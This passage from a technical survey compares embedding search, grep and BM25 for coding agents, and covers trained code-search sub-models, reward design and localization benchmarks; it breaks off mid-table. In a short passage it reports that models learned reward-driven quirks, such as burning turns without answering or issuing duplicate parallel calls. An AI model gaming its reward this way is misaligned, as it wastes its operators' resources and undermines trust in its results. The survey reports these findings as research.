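The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Comparing the query with every chunk is slow in a very large index, so many databases use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons and occasionally misses a close match.

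GitLab, a code-hosting company, offers this kind of search to agents. It retrieves the 64 nearest chunks by default, merges overlapping passages from the same file and returns up to 20 results (partiaga, 2026, *Semantic Code Search*).

Splitting code into fixed-size chunks can cut a function in half or separate a method from its class, so some tools split along function and class boundaries instead. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests one such tool, colgrep, which also stores a separate embedding for every token in a chunk. To score a chunk, colgrep finds the most similar chunk token for each query token and adds up those similarities. An exact name in the query therefore keeps more influence than it would if the whole chunk had a single embedding.

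Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each of the top results and reorders them. Reranking takes more time and cannot recover code that the first search missed.

### Keeping the index current

Like a symbol index or a code graph, an embedding index must be updated when the code changes. Stribling (2026), in *Securely indexing large codebases*, explains how Cursor finds the changes. Cursor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, for every file, and then builds a Merkle tree by computing each folder's hash from the hashes of the items inside. Editing a file changes only its hash and those of the folders above it, so Cursor can skip every folder whose hash still matches the server's copy. It splits the changed file into chunks again and creates embeddings only for the chunks with new text.

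Indexing a project with tens of thousands of files for the first time can take hours. Copies of a codebase within one organization are 92% similar on average, so Cursor shortens the wait by starting new users with a teammate's index. This cut the wait before the first search from at least four hours to about 21 seconds for the slowest 1% of projects. To keep users from seeing code they don't have, Cursor returns only results from files whose hashes the user's machine can supply.

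Even with that safeguard, the code goes to another company's server, so the security objection that Cherny raised for Claude Code still applies. colgrep avoids sending code out by running on the developer's own machine.

GitLab's design document *Code Embeddings* gives a rate of about 250 embeddings per minute, so embedding 10,000 new chunks would take about 40 minutes. The design does not support feature branches, the separate versions of the code in which developers usually prepare changes, so an agent working on one would search code that lacks its latest edits.

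The computation is cheap, however. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues estimate that embedding all fifteen projects in their study cost 43 cents. Most of the work is in building and running the system that detects changes and updates the index.

### What Cursor and GitHub report

*Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) gives Cursor's case for the index. Cursor tested its most-used models, with and without semantic search, on questions with known answers about codebases. Accuracy was 12.5% higher on average with semantic search, and the gain ranged from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

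Cursor also ran a live A/B test, in which two groups of users had the same model but only one group's agent had semantic search. The other group's agent relied on tools such as `grep`. Cursor measured two things:

- **Code retention**, or how much of the agent's code stayed in the user's codebase. It was 0.3% higher with semantic search, and 2.6% higher in codebases with at least 1,000 files.
- **Dissatisfied requests**, in which users asked for a correction or a further attempt. These were 2.2% more common without semantic search.

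The live effects are much smaller than the offline one, partly because many requests to an agent don't require any search. Jain gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable a 0.3% difference is. Cursor's encoder is also unusual. A language model reviews past agent sessions and ranks which code would have helped most at each step, and Cursor trains the encoder on those rankings. A general-purpose encoder might not do as well.

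In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* announced a similar tool for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. In GitHub's tests, which the announcement does not describe, tasks took 2% less time with no change in quality.

Cursor and GitHub both sell the agents they tested, so they have an interest in a good result. Even taken at face value, the figures from live use and from GitHub's tests show only a small average benefit. The benefit could still be large on the few requests where text search fails.

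### How a benchmark can favour embeddings

Embeddings usually score well above BM25 on code search benchmarks, yet Augment's agent did well with `grep` and `find`. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Embeddings vs. Grep*. They collected 1,265 queries for ten of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Some are Verified's issues, and the rest are the titles and descriptions of pull requests from 2022, 2023 and 2026. Each search method ranked the project's files, and a file counted as correct if the developers' change edited it.

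The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how high the correct files appear among the first ten results. If only one file is correct, the score is 1 when that file comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth. This table shows the lead of a code-specialized encoder over three versions of BM25. A minus sign means BM25 was ahead.

| Source of the queries | BM25 on chunks | BM25 on whole files | BM25 on whole files, with names added to the query |
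|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified issues | +0.121 | +0.034 | −0.081 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | +0.191 | +0.125 | −0.062 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | +0.128 | +0.089 | −0.059 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | +0.152 | +0.059 | −0.054 |

Researchers often run BM25 on the same chunks they made for the encoder. This puts BM25 at a disadvantage because a file's score is the score of its best chunk, so matches in different chunks don't add up. Running BM25 on whole files removed most of the encoder's lead on the Verified issues and about a third to three fifths of it on the pull requests.

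How a benchmark treats test files has a similarly large effect. A pull request usually edits tests along with the faulty code, and a benchmark can count those tests as correct answers or leave them out. The encoder ranked a test file first for 59% of the Verified issues, compared with 34% for BM25. Counting edited tests as correct raised the encoder's lead over whole-file BM25 from 0.034 to 0.165 on the same issues. Counting them can be reasonable, since a test can help an agent understand the expected behaviour, but a benchmark that does so measures something other than finding the code to repair.

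Standard text in pull requests also hurts BM25. Django's template includes headings and a checklist, and when these were left in, BM25 returned almost the same files for every Django query. Xue and colleagues removed such text before their main comparisons.

Xue and colleagues tried thirteen encoders. None had a statistically clear lead over BM25 at its best setting on the Verified issues or the 2026 pull requests, and seven were clearly behind on the Verified issues. They chose BM25's setting using the same queries they tested it on, which probably overstates its performance a little. The first ten results from the encoder in the table still included 10 to 19 percentage points more of the correct files than those from whole-file BM25, which matters to an agent that will open several results anyway.

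### Adding the missing names

The last column of the table shows a test of whether BM25 fails mainly because the query lacks the right names. Before each search, a large open model, qwen35-122B, read the query and, without seeing the repository or the answer, guessed what the code might contain, such as function names, module names and error terms. When Xue and colleagues added these guesses to the query, BM25 scored higher than the encoder in all four groups, though only its lead on the Verified issues was statistically clear.

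The names helped BM25 more than they helped the encoder. When both methods used the longer queries, BM25 led in three of the four groups. Descriptive phrases without the identifiers made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the names.

The model may have been trained on these well-known projects, in which case it was partly reproducing names from training instead of guessing them. BM25 with added names still scored 0.094 higher than the encoder on 116 pull requests opened after the model's release. The model is unlikely to have memorized those changes, but it could still have been trained on the projects, so the method may work less well on private code. It may also work less well with a weak model, since smaller models helped less.

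An agent that uses `grep` does something similar whenever it tries a likely function name, and it can search again if the guess fails. This may be why a large benchmark lead for embeddings doesn't carry over to agents.

### Embedding search inside an agent

Xue and colleagues tested this with mini-swe-agent, using qwen35-122B on 96 tasks from nine other Python projects. The agent edited exactly the right set of files on 13.5% of tasks with an ordinary shell, 14.6% with embedding search and 16.7% with BM25. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The rate varied much more between models, from 3% to 30% on a subset of 30 tasks. Xue and colleagues did not run the edited code, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent fixed the bug.

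An earlier version of this test wrongly favoured the shell because the repository's Git history still contained the developers' fix, which the agent found in 8 of 30 shell runs. After Xue and colleagues removed the history, the agent's success rate with the shell on those 30 tasks fell from 33.3% to 13.3%.

Lasbordes and colleagues found a larger benefit for small models. They trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to find the files relevant to an issue. For each model, they made one version that searched with `grep` and another that could also use colgrep. Both versions first learned from demonstrations by a larger model using the same tools. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right files.

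The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either one is low. These are Qwen3-1.7B's scores on 300 issues in seven languages other than Python:

| Stage of training | `grep` | colgrep | colgrep's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 29.4% | 17.0 |
| After demonstrations | 32.8% | 44.6% | 11.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.2% | 54.0% | 3.8 |

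One run shows how the two versions searched differently. A user of xarray, a library for labelled data, wanted the printed overview of a dataset to show units. The colgrep agent searched for a description of that overview and found `dataset_repr` in `formatting.py`, the right file. The `grep` agent searched for "unit" and "repr", followed a match into `dataset.py` and submitted the wrong file. It did not guess the name `dataset_repr`, though a larger model might have.

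`grep` was better at finding the exact place within a file. On SWE-bench Lite after reinforcement learning, the `grep` agent scored 25.1% for functions and the colgrep agent 9.5%. A version of the colgrep agent that was also rewarded for naming the right classes and functions reached only 13.8%. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact matching helps tell similar functions apart. Colgrep could also filter by exact text, but the agent rarely used this option.

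Embedding search also made the small agents less dependent on training in a particular programming language. When the demonstrations covered only Python, scores on the other seven languages fell by an average of 2.1 points with colgrep and 14.9 with `grep` across the three models. A description in English works for any programming language the encoder handles, while a good `grep` pattern often depends on the language's syntax.

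A version of the colgrep agent trained to keep its searches short used 29% fewer tokens than the `grep` agent. On a CPU, it took 20 seconds per issue, compared with 36 for the `grep` agent. On a GPU, where the language model runs much faster, the times were 1.9 and 2.2 seconds. None of these figures includes building the index.

Four of the five authors work at LightOn, the company that makes colgrep, so the comparison is not fully independent. But the two versions had matching training, and the paper also includes the results that favour `grep`.

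### Answering questions about a repository

Developers also ask agents to explain code, for example how a class checks its input. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues asked two kinds of agent 720 such questions about fifteen Python projects. One had an embedding index, a file reader and a tool for listing the project's structure. The other had a planner that could hand the search to a sub-agent, which used `grep` and file-reading tools and returned a short report. A separate model graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority view of three engineers on 84% of a sample of 800.

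| Model | Correct with the index | Correct with planner and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% |

The index agent was also cheaper, at $0.32 per correct answer compared with $0.74.

The 19-point difference can't be attributed only to using embeddings instead of `grep`, because the agents also divided the work differently. In 41.8% of the second agent's failures, the fault was in the hand-off between the planner and the sub-agent. Without those cases, it would have failed on 20.0% of questions, close to the index agent's 21.9%. This comparison is rough, since some of those runs might have failed anyway for another reason.

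The index agent had more failures in which it searched at length without finding the right code (338, compared with 242 for the second agent). Some of the second agent's search problems may be counted among its hand-off failures, but these counts are no evidence that embeddings were better at finding code. A single agent with `grep` and no planner would have been a more direct comparison.

The index agent's lead was smaller in larger projects, the opposite of the pattern in Cursor's live test. The two studies measured different things, and one covered only fifteen projects, so it remains unclear whether embeddings become more useful as a codebase grows.

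### A study of chat histories

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) used agents such as Claude Code and Codex to answer 116 questions that required recalling details from long chat histories, such as a user's preference or the date of an event. Despite its title, the paper is therefore not evidence about code search.

In the first experiment, `grep` beat embedding search in all ten combinations of model and agent when the results appeared directly in the conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, `grep` scored 93.1% and embedding search 83.6% in the researchers' own agent. In Claude Code, `grep` scored 76.7% and embedding search 75.0%. When the agent had to open a file to read the results, embedding search beat `grep` in five of the ten combinations.

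Even for chats, the result is not very stable. A second experiment included tests on the same full histories, and this time Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with embedding search than with `grep` in the researchers' agent (92.2% to 89.7%). That agent began its runs with 15 results from embedding search, so its `grep` runs may not test `grep` alone.

Sen and colleagues point out that answers in chats often depend on exact words. They say embeddings may do better when answers depend on something else, such as the meaning of code, and they do not claim that `grep` is better in general.

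### When each method works better

How embedding retrieval compares with text search depends most clearly on whether the query contains a distinctive name. Xue and colleagues sorted 604 queries by the rarest word each one shared with the correct file. The encoder led whole-file BM25 by 0.125 in the quarter where that word was most common, but trailed by 0.046 in the quarter where it was rarest. BM25 did better on a query that named the function `simplify_regexp`, while the encoder did better on one that described skipping the deletion of cached data "when culling offset is zero".

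The same pattern appeared in the agent test. The agent reached at least one correct file more often with embedding search than with BM25 when the query had few rare words, and less often when it had many.

These are averages, and it is hard to predict which method will suit a particular query. BM25 beat the encoder on about a quarter of the Verified issues, but none of the roughly 30 selection programs that Xue and colleagues tried could reliably choose the better method. Running both searches and combining the rankings worked better. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a file 1/(60 + its rank) from each list and adds the two values. A file ranked first in one list and seventh in the other scores 1/61 + 1/67, or 0.031, while a file ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores only 0.016.

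On 539 new queries from 91 projects, mostly in TypeScript, Go and Rust, this combination scored 0.551, compared with 0.533 for the encoder and 0.432 for BM25. Adding model-written names to the BM25 query raised the combination's score to 0.578. BM25's score is low partly because the scoring counted edited tests as correct. These results are a good reason for a developer who already has an index to keep text search alongside it, as Cursor does.

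Embeddings matter more when a program searches only once. Lasbordes and colleagues used each full issue as a single query, then used the correct answer to choose the best selection from the first ten files. With this method, colgrep had an F1 of 59.7% on SWE-bench Lite and BM25 had 53.7%. On the issues in other languages, the scores were 46.8% and 34.8%. Those gaps of 6 and 12 points are larger than the gaps of about 4 points between the trained colgrep and `grep` agents, which could rewrite their queries and read the results. A colgrep agent reached 67.3% on Lite without help from the answer. *SWE-Explore* likewise found that agents exploring a repository did better than conventional retrieval.

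Small models seem to benefit most from embeddings, because they have more trouble guessing names and recovering from bad guesses. Training can make up for much of this difficulty. It shrank the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, and CodeGrep, a trained search model, relies on text search. In Chai and colleagues' experiment, the strongest model gained nothing from embedding search alone. Cursor reports gains for every frontier model it tested, so strong models may still benefit when the questions are conceptual or the encoder was trained on agent sessions.

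For a strong agent fixing bugs in well-named code, plain text search is therefore a reasonable default. An index is more likely to be worth maintaining for conceptual questions, small models, and programs that get only one search. The independent comparisons all used indexes of fixed versions of the code, so they don't measure the errors an outdated index could cause while an agent is editing.

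## Separate models trained to search code

When the model that writes the fix also searches the code, irrelevant files and failed searches pile up in its context window. Several groups therefore use a separate model for the search, usually a smaller one. The search model reads code in its own context and returns a short list of locations for the main model to start from.

*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2025) reports that agents at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for code. Pan and colleagues argue that a separate search model saves the main model's more expensive tokens and keeps distracting text out of that model's context.

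*FastContext* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work a separate search model could save the main agent. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 issues in several programming languages. Reading and searching accounted for 56% of the agent's tool-use turns and 47% of its tokens.

### Dividing the work

FastContext is a search model that the main agent calls from the shell with a question in plain English. In one issue, fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps, crashed with an "Is a directory" error while downloading certificates from Amazon's S3 storage. The main agent, GPT-5.4, asked for the code that downloads, decrypts and imports the certificates. FastContext returned lines 97–116 of `s3_storage.rb`, plus one range of lines each from the file for importing certificates and the file for encrypting them.

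The fix belonged in the S3 code, and GPT-5.4 added a check there that skips directories. It used 303,000 tokens with FastContext, compared with 561,000 in its failed attempt without it.

FastContext has three read-only tools: `Read`, which opens a file, and `Glob` and `Grep`, which search like Claude Code's tools. It can make several calls in one turn, and the scaffold runs them in parallel. Cognition's SWE-grep makes up to eight calls per turn and has at most four turns, the last for its answer. Cognition found that raising the limit from four calls per turn to eight cut the number of turns from six to four, with equally good results. Fewer turns save time because each requires a round trip between the user's machine and the model's server.

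Part of SWE-grep's speed comes from running on Cerebras chips, where it produces over 650 tokens per second and its smaller version produces over 2,800. Claude Haiku 4.5 produces 140.

Both systems return locations instead of a summary of the code. Pan and colleagues give two reasons: a small model can draw a wrong conclusion and mislead the main model, and a program can grade a list of locations, which makes training easier.

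*NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the search between a "navigator" and "inspectors". The navigator looks for promising files and sends each one to an inspector, which starts with only the issue and that file. The inspector can follow function calls into other files, and it reports suspicious functions with an explanation. The navigator keeps lists of suspects and explored files, and a queue of files still to check. After each round of reports, it either sends out more inspectors or gives its answer.

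### Rewarding a good search

All these groups train their models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many searches, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on how much the answer overlaps with the files, functions or lines that developers changed in a known fix.

Precision is the share of returned locations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct locations that the model returned. The F-beta score combines them:

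```
F_beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall
         / (beta² × precision + recall)
```

With beta set to 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which treats the two equally. A beta below 1 gives more weight to precision. Suppose a fix needs four files. One search returns two files, both correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another returns eight files, including all four correct ones, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67. With beta at 0.5, the short list scores 0.83 and the long one 0.56:

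```
short list: 1.25 × 1 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.5) = 0.83
long list:  1.25 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.56
```

Cognition uses a beta of 0.5 because it found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code did. An agent can usually find a missing file with a few more searches, but it can't easily ignore irrelevant code already in its context. The post gives no figures for this finding.

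*CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same beta for the same reason, but not every reward favours precision. *CODESCOUT* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) agrees that precision matters more, yet its reward is the sum of the plain F1 scores for files, modules and functions. NINJA and FastContext also use F1, and Lasbordes and colleagues tried a version that favours recall. Training FastContext's smallest model raised its recall for functions on SWE-bench Verified from 47% to 68%, but lowered its precision from 37% to 33%.

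A known fix also omits code that an agent needs to read but not change. Chen and colleagues filled some of this gap using 67,074 recorded agent runs. They counted a file as correct if an agent had opened it and then reasoned about it at some length, and if a language model judged it relevant.

Models can also learn unwanted behavior from a reward. The largest CodeScout model began to use up its turns without answering, until Sutawika and colleagues added a bonus for finishing on the last allowed turn. Cognition's small models quickly learned to make the maximum number of parallel calls, many of them duplicates. FastContext's reward includes a bonus for parallel calls, but Sutawika and colleagues found that such bonuses made CodeScout worse.

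### How well the trained models search

CodeScout shows how much training can do without special tools. Its models have 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters and search through an ordinary terminal. These are the F1 scores of the largest one on SWE-bench Verified, beside other models using the same terminal:

| Model | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| CodeScout-14B | 68.6% | 40.3% |
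| GPT-5 | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 61.8% |

CodeScout-14B also beat RepoNavigator-32B by about 6 points at finding functions, although RepoNavigator-32B is a trained model more than twice its size and has a tool for jumping to definitions. By the end of training, CodeScout-14B used almost nothing but ripgrep and `sed`. It still scored well below the large general models, so the reasons to use it are price and speed. The large models needed a reminder to submit an answer. Without one, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept searching until they ran out of turns and scored close to zero.

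NINJA's results suggest that separate contexts can matter more than training. With the untrained model Qwen3-Coder-30B, NINJA's top five answers were correct at the function level for 71.1% of SWE-bench Lite tasks. When Fang and colleagues merged the navigator and inspectors into one agent with one context, this fell to 41.5%. Most of the drop seems to come from losing the division of work, since NINJA still reached 63.4% when limited to about as many tokens as the merged agent used. The merged agent used only half as many tokens as the full system, so stopping too soon may explain some of the drop. Training raised the full system's score from 71.1% to 77.3%.

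### CodeGrep and the cost of a repair

CodeGrep is a 14-billion-parameter model that makes up to eight calls per turn over at most four turns. Chen and colleagues added its list of files to the prompt of an OpenHands agent running a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which they did not train. They did the same with the top two files from BM25 and from Jina, an embedding model. Precision and recall come from a separate set of issues, and the other columns from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

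| Source of the files | Precision | Recall | Issues resolved | Rounds per resolved issue | Tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.8% | 23.0 | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 37.5% | 38.6% | 25.2% | 22.9 | 763,000 |
| Jina | 44.5% | 46.8% | 25.8% | 23.2 | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 67.7% | 43.5% | 27.0% | 19.6 | 514,000 |

CodeGrep's average F-beta score was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for Jina and 0.36 for BM25. CodeGrep found slightly fewer of the relevant files than Jina did, so its advantage comes entirely from precision. It returned 1.3 files on average.

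The agent used 15% fewer rounds and 19% fewer tokens per resolved issue with CodeGrep than without it. Some of that difference is because it resolved different issues in the two setups. On the 96 issues it resolved in both, it used 9% fewer rounds and 15% fewer tokens with CodeGrep, which is a fairer estimate of the saving.

The evidence that CodeGrep helps resolve more issues is weak. The agent resolved 135 issues with it and 129 without it. It resolved 96 issues both ways, 39 only with CodeGrep and 33 only without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Two earlier versions of CodeGrep also scored above the baseline, and Chen and colleagues call the gain reproducible. But they compared all three versions with the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would have made every version look good.

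A Django issue shows where the savings come from. Adding an optional one-to-one link between database tables crashed on SQLite because the class `OneToOneField` always marks its column as unique. Without CodeGrep, the agent searched repeatedly for `oauth2`, a name from the user's example that doesn't occur in Django. It used 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens without producing a patch. CodeGrep's list included `related.py`, where the class is defined, and the agent fixed the bug in 15 actions with 307,000 tokens.

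Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps only above a precision threshold, somewhere between 45% and 68%. Their data fit this poorly. CodeGrep's first version had a precision of 64.1% but saved less than 1% of the tokens, while Jina saved 7% with a precision of 44.5%. The BM25 results do support the narrower claim that bad suggestions waste tokens. On the issues that the agent resolved both with and without BM25's files, the files raised its token use by 39%.

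On a random selection of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, SWE-grep also made Windsurf's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 much faster, but the agent completed the same number of tasks as it did without SWE-grep.

### When more issues were resolved

Sutawika and colleagues gave CodeScout-14B's answers to two main models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-4B went from solving 13.4% of the issues to 17.2% and used 17% fewer input tokens. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 45.2% to 46.0%, a gain of only four issues out of 500, and used 5% fewer input tokens. The stronger model may have gained less because it could already find most of the code it needed.

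FastContext's results don't follow that pattern so neatly, because it helped large models as well. These are the results with its trained 4-billion-parameter model, on SWE-bench Multilingual and on 200 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro:

| Main model | Benchmark | Resolved alone | Resolved with FastContext | Main model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multilingual | 71.7% | 74.7% | −26% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 46.0% | 48.5% | −14% |
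| GLM-5.1 | Multilingual | 72.3% | 73.7% | −22% |
| GLM-5.1 | Pro | 17.5% | 22.5% | −18% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Multilingual | 76.3% | 78.3% | −11% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Pro | 31.0% | 33.5% | −9% |

Each gain was only four to ten issues, but all six comparisons showed a gain, and together they add up to 39 more issues repaired in 1,500 attempts. That is better evidence of extra repairs than CodeGrep's single comparison. The paper's headline figures, a gain of up to 5.5 points and a saving of up to 60%, come from runs in which GPT-5.4 did the separate search. The best gain with a trained search model was 5 points.

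Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, which introduced FastContext to GPT-5.4 but also instructed it to read no more than about 80 lines at a time, never reread code, and rule out two other causes of the bug before submitting. If the runs without FastContext lacked these rules, the comparison measures the effect of the rules as well as the search model. GPT-5.4 called FastContext only 162 times across the 300 Multilingual tasks, so it worked on at least 138 of them without using FastContext.

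The token savings in the table also don't count the tokens FastContext used, which came to 22.6 million over those 300 tasks, or about 75,000 per task. With those included, total token use fell by about 10%, not 26%. The cost fell by a larger percentage because a small model's tokens are cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate a cost of $282 without FastContext and $213 with it, including $4.52 for the search model.

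NINJA reports by far the largest gain. When Fang and colleagues gave the locations it found to mini-swe-agent with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of Verified issues resolved rose from 28.8% to 45.2%. Locations from the merged, single-context version raised it only to 33.2%, so search quality mattered in this test.

But 28.8% is a low starting point. mini-swe-agent resolved 52.8% of the same benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so the set-up may have kept the agent from searching properly by itself. An agent that already searched well would have less to gain. NINJA also didn't reduce total token use. It saved the main model about 1,500 tokens per issue, but its own searches on SWE-bench Lite used 32,000 to 52,000.

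### Acting on a partial view

A main model that receives only a few locations may not detect that something is missing. FastContext's prompt increases this risk by instructing GPT-5.4 to rely on the list and not repeat a broad search, although GPT-5.4 can still send FastContext a more specific query. Zhang and colleagues warn that the agent may then overlook tests, callers or configuration files and write an incomplete fix.

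The rewards also encourage search models to leave out useful code. A search model graded against the lines that developers changed loses points for returning an unchanged function that calls the faulty one, even if the main model needs to see it. Giving precision more weight increases the penalty. CodeGrep's labels include some files that agents only read, but CodeGrep still misses more than half of the relevant files on average, with a recall of 43.5%.

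Cognition relies on the main agent to search again, but a list presented with confidence could stop the agent from looking further, much as the first relevant matches did in the Ansible case.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Some of the 33 issues that the OpenHands agent resolved without CodeGrep but not with it may be examples, but the issues an agent resolves also vary between runs. The many hand-off failures between Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' planner and sub-agent are a clearer warning.

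An agent that relies too little on the search model's results can also use more commands and tokens. For an issue in Hugo, a website generator, FastContext listed many irrelevant paths ahead of the useful ones. GPT-5.4 then searched the repository itself and resolved the issue, but its read and search commands rose from 83 to 170, and its tokens from 2.0 million to 3.6 million.

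## How to measure whether an agent found the right code

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, CoSIL, which searches a graph of the code, was less likely than almost every text-search agent to find the files that needed changing. On the SWE-Explore benchmark, however, Zhang and colleagues found that CoSIL covered 79% of the relevant lines, while Claude Code, Codex and the other general coding agents each covered less than 20%. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues counted the files that developers had edited, while Zhang and colleagues counted the lines that successful agents had read.

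A localization score compares an agent's answer with a reference answer. Researchers take the reference from the developers' patch, expert judgement, or records of successful runs, and this choice can affect which tool scores highest.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision, recall and F1 can be calculated for lines of code as well as files. Precision is then the share of the lines an agent read that were needed, and recall is the share of the needed lines that it read.

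Suppose an issue requires lines 100–140 of one file and lines 20–29 of another, or 51 lines in total. The agent reads lines 81–180 of the first file and never opens the second. Of the 100 lines it read, 41 were needed, so its precision is 0.41. It read 41 of the 51 needed lines, so its recall is 0.80, and its F1 is 0.54. It found one of the two files, so its file recall is 0.5.

Now suppose the developers' fix changed only lines 118–120 of the first file, and that several successful agents all read lines 61–200 of the first file and 1–60 of the second. A second, more selective agent reads only lines 115–125 of the first file. These are the two agents' F1 scores against each possible reference:

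| Reference answer | Lines in the reference | F1 of the agent that read 100 lines | F1 of the agent that read 11 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines the developers changed | 3 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Lines experts judged necessary | 51 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Lines successful agents read | 200 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The selective agent wins easily on the first reference and loses on the other two, although neither agent's reading has changed.

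Many of the studies in earlier sections used a simpler measure, which is whether an agent's top five answers include everything that needed changing. An agent fails if it misses any of that code, but it isn't penalized for listing extra code. For example, an agent that lists the only file that needed changing and four irrelevant ones gets full marks.

### Code that the developers changed

The gold patch is the easiest reference to obtain because every merged pull request already contains one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses it to assess finished repairs, counting a bug as localized if the files an agent edited include every file the developers edited. Codex localized 75% of the bugs, Claude Code 66%, Gemini CLI 49% and Qwen Code 40%. The paper describes such localization as necessary for a correct fix, but also notes that an equivalent patch may change different files.

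*MemRepair* (2026), which describes an agent for repairing security flaws, reports many working fixes that counted as localization failures. In some cases, the developers had corrected a low-level function, while the agent blocked the bad input in the code that called it. In others, the developers had also edited files of declarations, while the agent changed only the code needed to stop the crash.

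*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in cases where the same model had fixed the same bug at least twice, with different hints or none about where to look. On SWE-bench Verified, the successful fixes changed different files in 12% of 1,095 cases and different lines in 39%. On Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, the figures were 10% and 45%. The hints may have made the fixes more varied. Even so, for small bugs, the files the developers changed look like a fairly safe reference, unlike the exact lines they changed.

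In Verified, 20% of the gold patches only add lines, so the old code has no faulty line for an agent to find. In 8% of the tasks, every change falls outside the existing functions, so a benchmark that scores functions has no existing function to count as the right answer.

A gold patch also leaves out code that an agent must understand but not change. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels both this code and the code to edit, for embedding models to retrieve. One Django request, to merge two database migration steps, has one passage to edit and 58 that help explain whether the change is valid. The average request has 10 passages in the set for edits and 41 in the set for broader context.

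This difference affects the scores in opposite ways, because having more correct answers makes it easier to rank a few of them highly but harder to return them all. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's nDCG@10, which is higher when correct answers are near the top of the list, was 0.20 for code to edit and 0.34 for broader context. But its first 100 results included 48% of the code to edit and only 42% of the broader context. A retrieval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much code counted as correct.

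### Code that experts judged necessary

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which experienced developers marked the gold context by hand. It has 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The issues come from four existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers favoured hard issues, such as those that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread across distant parts of a repository.

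The annotators started from the edits in the gold patch. From each edit, they followed function calls, class inheritance and data flow, and marked the code a programmer would need to make the change. Annotating an issue took about 40 minutes on average. The resulting gold contexts average about 460 lines across four files.

To check that a context was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 the marked code, with no access to the rest of the repository, and let it write five patches. The context counted as sufficient if at least one patch passed the issue's tests. A second annotator then removed code that seemed redundant. If every patch failed, two more annotators marked the issue independently, and all three agreed on a final version. Some gold contexts may therefore have the annotators' agreement but no working patch to support them.

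GPT-5 might also have fixed some of the issues without the marked code, since the repositories are public and it could have seen them in training. *VulContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 code changes that introduced security flaws, controls for this by also testing models without the gold context. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27% of attempts when it saw only the change and in 75% when it also saw the gold context. A similar control for ContextBench would show how much the marked code contributed.

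Gold context might also depend on which patch the annotators traced it from. The researchers examined 82 issues for which they had alternative patches that passed the tests, and traced a context from each patch. On average, 95% of the code that appeared in either context appeared in both. This suggests that gold context is more stable than the list of edited lines. But the researchers had chosen patches that were equivalent in meaning, and a fix at a different level of the program, like some of MemRepair's, could depend on different code.

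Gold context may also include too much. ContextBench aims to keep it compact but does not claim that it is the smallest sufficient set. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can do with less. On 70 tasks from Verified that needed changes to several files, the researchers gave a model the exact code to edit. The model resolved no more issues when it also had an outline of the rest of each file than when the rest was deleted. However, the model did not have to find the code itself. An agent that doesn't know where the bug is may need the surrounding code to find it, even if it doesn't need that code to write the fix.

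### How four models scored on ContextBench

The researchers ran four models in mini-swe-agent on the 500 issues of ContextBench's Lite subset. Before submitting a patch, each model had to list the code it had used to write it. The scores in this table are for those lists, which left out some of the needed code that the models had read along the way:

| Model | File recall | Line precision | Line recall | Line F1 | Issues resolved |
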